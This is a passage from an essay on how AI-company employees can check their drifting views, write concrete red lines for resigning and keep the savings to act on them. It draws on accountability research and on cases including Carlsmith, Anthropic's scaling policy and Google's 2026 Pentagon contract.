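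An earlier experiment shows why the audience's views and the timing matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their thoughts and positions on four issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their positions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half the groups wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and half afterwards.

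The results supported Tetlock and colleagues' predictions. People who knew the listener's politics shifted towards the listener's views. People who did not know those politics and had not yet taken a position thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections. Those who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it.

An employee who discusses their job with a friend in AI safety usually knows what the friend thinks and has already committed to a position by taking the job. Both can distort what the employee says. They may claim to be more worried than they are, or they may defend the company more firmly than before. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier study in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A hostile friend could have a similar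 effect on an employee.

Agreeing on the check before taking the job would help, because the employee has less to defend then. The outside friend can keep their own estimate private until the employee has written a new one. The employee will usually have some idea of what a friend thinks about AI, but could at least choose someone who would not be disappointed by either answer.

The outsider also has to decide what to judge. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers considered whether agencies should hold intelligence analysts accountable for their reasoning or for the accuracy of their forecasts. Checks of reasoning can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. Scoring forecasts avoids some of that, but it can be unfair, and people who were wrong can say they were only wrong about the timing.

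Nobody can usefully score a forecast of catastrophe, because the result would come too late. But an employee can add smaller predictions to the record, such as whether the company will delay a release if a model fails a safety test, or whether the safety team will have more staff in a year. An employee who is repeatedly too optimistic about such questions gets some of the feedback that Google's traders got every quarter, and has a reason to doubt their forecast of catastrophe too.

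### Carlsmith's public statement

Carlsmith publicly did something close to the first step. Announcing his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He thought no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and he expected to be substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. He explained that he was joining anyway because he thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked, and that his own work there could be worthwhile even if the company was harmful overall.

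He acknowledged that the job might distort his views, since a company can be an echo chamber and people are "quite epistemically permeable". He felt lucky to have worked out and published many of his core views on AI beforehand, and he planned to stay in touch with people who hold varied opinions. But he would not promise that nothing he learned would move his views closer to his colleagues', because he did not think he had strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

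That refusal seems right, because someone who vows never to be persuaded gives up the benefit of learning anything. But the later Carlsmith then has to judge whether his reasons for changing were good. Others can judge too, because he has published his views. The phrase "double-digit" would not help them much, since an estimate could fall from 60 percent to 12 percent and still fit it. His written reasons are more useful, because readers can ask which he has abandoned and why.

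Some readers questioned Carlsmith straight away. One objected that his bolded sentences gave a very different impression from the rest of the essay. Another asked what conditions would justify Anthropic dropping out of the race, a possibility he had raised himself. A third asked why he had not signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but was unsure what sort of public support to require, and might still sign.

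The criticism of his equity prompted him to think the matter through and explain his reasons at length, though he did not turn the equity down. He and his outside critics can revisit those reasons later. The critics got this explanation only because he had written so openly, and most employees have no comparable readership.

### A conversation every six months

In a 2026 post, the blogger Lovkush described a house party where a friend was telling a capabilities researcher from Anthropic that people who work for frontier companies are committing an evil act. Lovkush then spoke to the researcher alone and suggested that employees of these companies should publish what would make them leave. The researcher thought this would become a box-ticking exercise, with people copying and pasting a standard statement that had no consequences.

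Lovkush suggested instead that employees post a short statement every six months saying they had reflected on the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. They could copy and paste that too, but Lovkush guessed that most people would not claim to have reflected if they hadn't. As the two talked, the idea became a conversation every six months with somebody such as Lovkush, to help the researcher explore their own views. The researcher said it would be adversarial and feel like an inquisition. Lovkush answered that it would be one to one and on the researcher's terms, that the researcher could stop at any time, and that the aim would be to understand them, not to change their mind.

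The researcher started to ask how Lovkush would feel about discussing the big things in Lovkush's life every six months, but did not finish the question. Lovkush thought such discussions would obviously be useful, and that the researcher had realized this too.

Research on accountability gives some support to both of the researcher's objections. Tetlock and Mellers warn that checks of reasoning can turn into rituals. And a researcher who has just heard the party's host call their work evil is likely to expect hostile questioning from the host's friend, even if the friend promises to be gentle. The same conversation might go better with someone the researcher had chosen before joining Anthropic.

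Lovkush was confident that part of the researcher believed they should not work at Anthropic. This is a guess about a stranger's mind, and Lovkush admits that the memory of the evening is "extremely shaky". The researcher may not have wanted to commit to regular interviews with someone they had met at a party. Lovkush also asked whether an AI system that causes human extinction could possibly exist within the next 10, 20 or 40 years, and the researcher immediately said yes. But someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could say yes as readily as someone who puts it at 50. Without an earlier estimate for comparison, the answer also does not show whether the researcher's view had changed. Lovkush told the researcher that the offer was real, but the two did not exchange contact details.

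## Red lines written in advance and the means to quit

A check can show an employee that their view has moved, but it doesn't oblige them to act. Someone who decided before joining which red lines would make them resign can still resign on time after years of drift, provided that they recognise when one has been crossed and have enough savings to leave.

### From a vague line to a usable one

An employee whose red line is "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" has to judge when that has happened, because the company won't announce it. By then, they may have grown used to the recklessness. The line also sets no date for leaving, and nobody else knows about it.

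A usable red line names an event the employee could observe, what they will do, by when, and who will ask them about it. Someone worried about rushed releases might first write, "I will resign within 30 days if the company releases a model in breach of its own safety policy, and my friend Maya will ask me about this twice a year." This has all four parts, but the company can rewrite the policy so that the release no longer breaches it.

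Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. That may be true, but an employee whose red line was a breach of the policy would have had no grounds to resign, because changing a policy does not breach it.

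A personal line should therefore describe the conduct itself or refer to a dated copy of the policy. An employee who keeps a copy from the day they joined could write:

- Yellow line: "If the company drops or weakens any promise in my copy to hold back a dangerous model, I will write down within two weeks whether I would have joined under the new policy. I will discuss the answer with Maya within a month."
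- Red line: "If the company releases a model that its own tests place above the danger threshold in my copy, without the safeguards my copy requires, I will give notice within 30 days. Maya has both lines and will ask me about them every January and July, and after every major release."

These lines still leave room for argument. If the company gives a dangerous model to 20 trusted customers, the employee may decide that this isn't really a release. A line is easiest to reinterpret when nobody else has a say in what it means, so the employee can settle a few borderline cases in writing before joining and let Maya decide the rest. But Maya can't see confidential test results, so a line that depends on them needs a public substitute, such as the company's failure to publish a safety report.

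### If-then plans

Psychologists call a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" an implementation intention. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. Its successor, *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024), covered 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, and when people had rehearsed them and strongly wanted to reach the goal.

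These results favour writing the line as an if-then sentence and rereading it now and then. But most of the plans were for things like exercising or finishing an assignment, which are much easier than resigning. The people in these studies generally still wanted to do what they had planned, and the plan helped them remember and get started. An employee whose values have drifted may remember the line but no longer want to keep it. Since the plans work less well for people who care less about the goal, a written line probably protects better against procrastination than against a change of heart, which is a reason to involve Maya.

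### When there is no single event

Rogero, who advises against taking these jobs at all, doubts that there will be one clear tipping point. Rogero was writing about people who stay inside a company to sound an alarm and may wait for unmistakable proof until it is too late. The same could happen to someone waiting for a red line to be crossed. A company might shorten its safety tests by a few days with each model, and no single cut would seem worth resigning over.

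Some experimental evidence suggests that people overlook gradual change. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman asked participants to act as auditors and approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. Participants were more likely to accept inflated estimates when the inflation had grown gradually over many rounds than when it appeared suddenly. A career is very different, since the participants judged strangers' guesses in a short session, while employees have years to notice a change and much more reason to care. Harvard also revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct, which she denies. The allegations concerned four other papers, but this result deserves less weight until independent teams have repeated it.

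An employee can guard against gradual change by comparing the company with how it was when they joined, rather than how it was last month. If safety testing took eight weeks then, the red line could be "less than four weeks for any major model", which would apply even if the time were cut in small steps. They could also tie a line to a date and a friend's judgment: "I will leave on 31 December 2028 unless Maya, having read what I wrote before I joined, agrees that I should stay." The employee then needs a reason to stay, rather than a particular event to make them leave. The drawback is that a useful safety researcher might leave because Maya misunderstood the work.

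### Being able to afford it

Employees who can't afford to resign have a strong reason to decide that the company has not quite crossed the line. Living below one's salary builds savings and makes them last longer. Suppose two employees each take home $240,000 a year after tax. One spends $90,000 and saves $150,000, so each year of work pays for 20 months without a job. The other spends $220,000 and saves $20,000, which would last about five weeks.

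Equity complicates this, because it can make an employee rich on paper while most of the wealth still depends on the company. The safest approach is to budget as if unvested equity were worth nothing, and to sell some vested equity whenever the company's rules allow. Selling may also make it easier to find the next job. 80,000 Hours notes that governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring someone who still has a financial stake in an AI company.

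Visa status can also make it hard to quit. A foreign employee on an American H-1B work visa usually has at most 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Such an employee could start looking for another employer willing to sponsor them as soon as a yellow line is crossed, rather than waiting until they quit over a red line.

A company can also make leaving more expensive. OpenAI's exit agreements did this until May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. An employee who counted on that equity as emergency savings could have lost it by speaking up, just when they needed the money.

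Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. The New York Times reported that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. After the public outcry, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also released former employees from their promises, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on either when he refused.

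80,000 Hours thinks that a frontier AI company could still put pressure on people who leave. Before accepting an offer, a candidate can ask for the exit documents and for written confirmation that leaving without signing anything would not affect vested equity or the right to sell it. A company may also pay people to stay. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, feared that if several senior colleagues threatened to resign together, Google could break up the group by offering some members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. A large enough bonus could tempt even people who had budgeted for losing their equity.

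### The pledge against autonomous weapons

Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon tested a red line that some of its most senior AI staff had drawn publicly eight years earlier. In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human intervention (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed as an individual. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) names other signatories, including Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist.

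As a red line, the pledge was incomplete. It did not define "support" or specify whether signatories should resign if their employer sold AI to an army that wanted autonomous weapons. It also did not appoint anyone to question them.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified projects for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Experts consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) considered the restrictions unenforceable.

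Turner had spent months trying to prevent this. He organised a petition to Dean and wrote a 25-page proposal for stricter terms, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an answer. He left on 9 June, according to his account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and had no other job when he published the account.

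Turner had started thinking about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign. Colleagues had less reason to prepare. In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, a researcher says that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in. When it did, many employees learned of the deal from news stories shared in group chats. A friend outside the company who follows the news may therefore notice a crossed line before the employee does.

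The secrecy of classified work also affects how to word a red line. An employee who resolved to leave "if the military uses our model in an autonomous weapon" might never find out that it had. The terms of a contract are easier to discover, so a better line would be "if we sign a military contract that does not let us refuse such uses".

### The signatories who stayed

Turner thinks that signatories who remained at Google had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer held it, or quit. He anticipates the defence that failing to forbid autonomous weapons in a contract is not the same as supporting them. He replies that Google gave up its power to restrict how a military that wants such weapons uses the company's AI, and that not knowing the result is no excuse. This is a reasonable reading of "support", but the pledge does not settle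 whether it is the right one.

In Google's defense, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026) that the company supports government work in areas like logistics, cybersecurity and translation, and still agrees that AI should not power autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google had also withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The Next Web saw this as a distinction between selling general-purpose AI and building particular weapons, but doubted that the distinction means much on classified networks.

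Such statements can also make a red line meaningless. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI both claimed the same red lines, although Google had reportedly accepted looser terms. If two companies can claim the same line under different contracts, readers learn little from the claim about what either would refuse. An employee's public line could lose its meaning in the same way, much as the Anthropic researcher warned Lovkush. Stating a response and a deadline makes this less likely, because readers can see whether the person kept to them.

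Hassabis told his biographer, in remarks Turner quotes, that it was unrealistic to create "bright-line principles years in advance", because people would probably draw them in the wrong places. He had once sought a more independent legal structure for DeepMind, but came to prefer building trust with Google and having a say when problems arose. In February 2025 Google removed its ban on weapons work from its AI principles. Hassabis defended the removal in an interview with TIME, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. He maintained that the principles had not changed, because the benefits of a project always had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

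Turner replies that this is not a principle, because a principle should stop people from talking themselves out of something later. He also doubts the value of Hassabis's seat at the table, because the contract contained no binding concessions to the employees who objected.

But Hassabis is right that a fixed line can keep someone from acting on good new evidence. Someone who signed in 2018 might honestly have concluded since then that democracies need autonomous weapons to defend themselves. An employee can allow for this by changing a line only after explaining the reasons to their outside friend and waiting, say, three months. They should also rule out changes while the company is considering what the line forbids. Google's revision of its principles would arguably have passed that test, because Google made it openly and 14 months before the contract. The signers made no such revision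 to their individual pledges. It is also hard to see how removing an explicit ban left Google's principles unchanged.

Dean's case is less clear. He went further than most, publicly signing a legal brief in support of Anthropic, which had refused similar terms from the Pentagon. But he stayed when Google signed its contract. He left in August 2026. Turner then added a note to his essay saying Dean had honoured his pledge, while admitting that no public information linked the departure to the contract.

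Reports give other reasons for Dean's departure. He left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. According to GeekWire, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Dean wanted to "try something new", and Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks. Google invested in the company and agreed to provide its computing power for a year or more. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Fortune (2026) several explanations for the wider run of departures, including rivals' pay and stock, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. The contract may have mattered to Dean privately, but his departure is not evidence that the pledge worked.

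### Counting the lines that held

In 2018, more than 4,600 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. At least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The 2026 protest did not have that effect. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal channels they once used to organise. A red line is therefore a poor way to change a company's decisions unless the employee is very hard to replace, but it can still keep someone from doing work they decided in advance not to do.

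How often it does so is unknown, because resignations are much easier to see than abandoned red lines. Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly cited the contract as their reason for resigning. Others may have left for the same reason without saying so. Over 600 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work, but the letter did not commit them to leave, and nobody recorded how many had privately promised themselves to do so.
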